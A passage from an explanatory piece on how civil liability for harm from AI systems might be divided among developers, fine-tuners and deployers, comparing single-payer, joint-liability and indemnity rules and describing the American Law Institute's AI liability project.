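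Andrea Bertolini, an Italian law professor, revived the idea of a single payer in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a 2025 study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee. The study recommends making a single operator strictly liable for a high-risk AI system. The patient would know whom to sue and would not have to work out what each firm contributed to the harm.

The weakness of channelling is its effect on the firms it exempts from liability. The table uses the earlier example of three solvent firms that could each install one safeguard, with $12 million of expected harm if none did. The firms are assumed not to bargain around the rule.

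| Rule | Who installs a safeguard | Remaining harm plus safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Only the deployer pays | Deployer | $10.9 million |
| Only the developer pays | Developer | $10.2 million |
| A shield protects the developer, and the fine-tuner and deployer pay 60% and 40% | Fine-tuner and deployer | $9.1 million |
| One firm pays the patient, then recovers from each careless firm the harm it should have prevented | All three | $7.3 million |

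Making a single firm pay does worse here than shielding the developer, because it removes the incentive to take care from two firms instead of one. The ranking of the first three rows would change if the developer's safeguard prevented much more harm. The last row shows that a single-payer rule can preserve good incentives if the payer can recover from careless firms. Nuclear law mostly excludes that recovery, but governments license nuclear plants and inspect them closely. AI suppliers face much lighter supervision, so a single-operator rule for AI needs strong rights of recovery.

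A small clinic responsible for paying would need expensive insurance and might have trouble proving a claim against a developer that holds most of the records. A large developer can pay more easily but knows less about how the clinic supervises patients. For an open model, a rule based on continuing control would usually place liability on the fine-tuner or the clinic. That protects volunteer developers, but it gives commercial developers another reason to release weights and give up control of the model.

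### Joint liability that contracts cannot push downstream

Joint liability is as convenient for the patient as having a single firm pay, but it keeps several firms responsible. Developers can partly undo this by contract if they make their customers repay them. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) proposes a joint duty for the developer and the deployer that the developer could not pass downstream by contract.

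They first divide AI systems by how firms deploy them and where problems with the data originate:

| Source of the problem | System deployed once | System updated continuously |
|---|---|---|
| Events outside the firms' and users' control, such as facts that change | Developer liable | Developer liable |
| Strategic behaviour, such as planting biased data | Deployer liable | Developer and deployer jointly liable |

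A camera that reads number plates at a car park belongs in the first column. If the country changes its plate design, the developer should supply an update. If a driver uses a fake plate, the car park should bear the loss. A chatbot belongs in the second column because it keeps receiving new data and feedback from users. The developer and deployer should both protect it against manipulation, since the deployer may see the problem first but be unable to correct the model.

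Kretschmer and colleagues argue that putting too much liability on developers would favour large companies, which can bear legal risk more easily, and could steer development towards products for which developers have little liability. For open-source models, they would place liability mainly on the deployer that adapts the model. Under their proposal, developers would escape liability only if they disclosed enough about their inputs, such as training data.

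The table has no obvious category for accidental damage from fine-tuning, such as when a fine-tuner weakens a model's refusals by training it on harmless transcripts. That fine-tuner is neither reacting to outside events nor manipulating the system. The rule for open models can also be unfair to a fine-tuner that inherits a hidden flaw, although the disclosure condition would help if courts applied it strictly.

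The duty that developers could not pass on is also limited to correcting unlawful outcomes quickly, for example by stopping the assistant from repeating dangerous advice. This would protect later patients, but a patient who had already been injured would need a separate right to damages.

Legislators could extend the idea to damages by making some indemnities unenforceable. In the three-firm example, the developer's share was $3 million, and an indemnity from a solvent fine-tuner reduced that to zero. Without the indemnity, the developer could still raise its prices. If it expected one such injury a year and had 1,000 customers, it would charge each $3,000 more. But preventing the injury would save it $3 million, at least until it had to lower its prices again, whereas under the indemnity it would save nothing. The developer therefore has more incentive to prevent injuries when it raises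 prices than when it is indemnified, even if customers bear the cost in both cases.

The best argument against such a ban is that some indemnities are useful. A hospital group with its own AI engineers may want to accept the whole risk in exchange for a lower price. A five-person fine-tuner may be able to sell to that group only if the group promises to cover claims. A narrower rule could void standard terms that make customers pay for a developer's own carelessness but allow individually negotiated indemnities. The developer would have to prove that a real negotiation took place.

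An insolvent firm cannot pay even under a strict ban, so joint liability could bankrupt a small developer because of a customer's mistakes. Legislators could limit that risk by making a developer with a small share of responsibility liable only for that share, but some patients would then not be fully compensated.

### The American Law Institute's project

The American Law Institute, which wrote the component-supplier and apportionment rules that many courts use, began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024. Mark Geistfeld of New York University leads the drafting. The project focuses on physical harm, such as bodily injury and property damage. It will produce "Principles", which recommend what the law should be, rather than a Restatement, because courts have decided few AI cases that a Restatement could summarise.

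The Institute does not appear to have approved a rule for dividing liability among a developer, a fine-tuner and a deployer. Its older rules therefore remain the starting point, and they let each state choose who pays a bankrupt firm's share of the damages.

The new Principles could help courts before Congress acts, because judges can adopt them without a statute. They would be most useful on two questions that the AI LEAD Act handles badly: whether fine-tuning that the developer authorised makes the fine-tuner a manufacturer, and whether a developer that hosts the altered model remains responsible for it. Judges would not have to follow the Principles, and could not use them to override a statute that shields developers.
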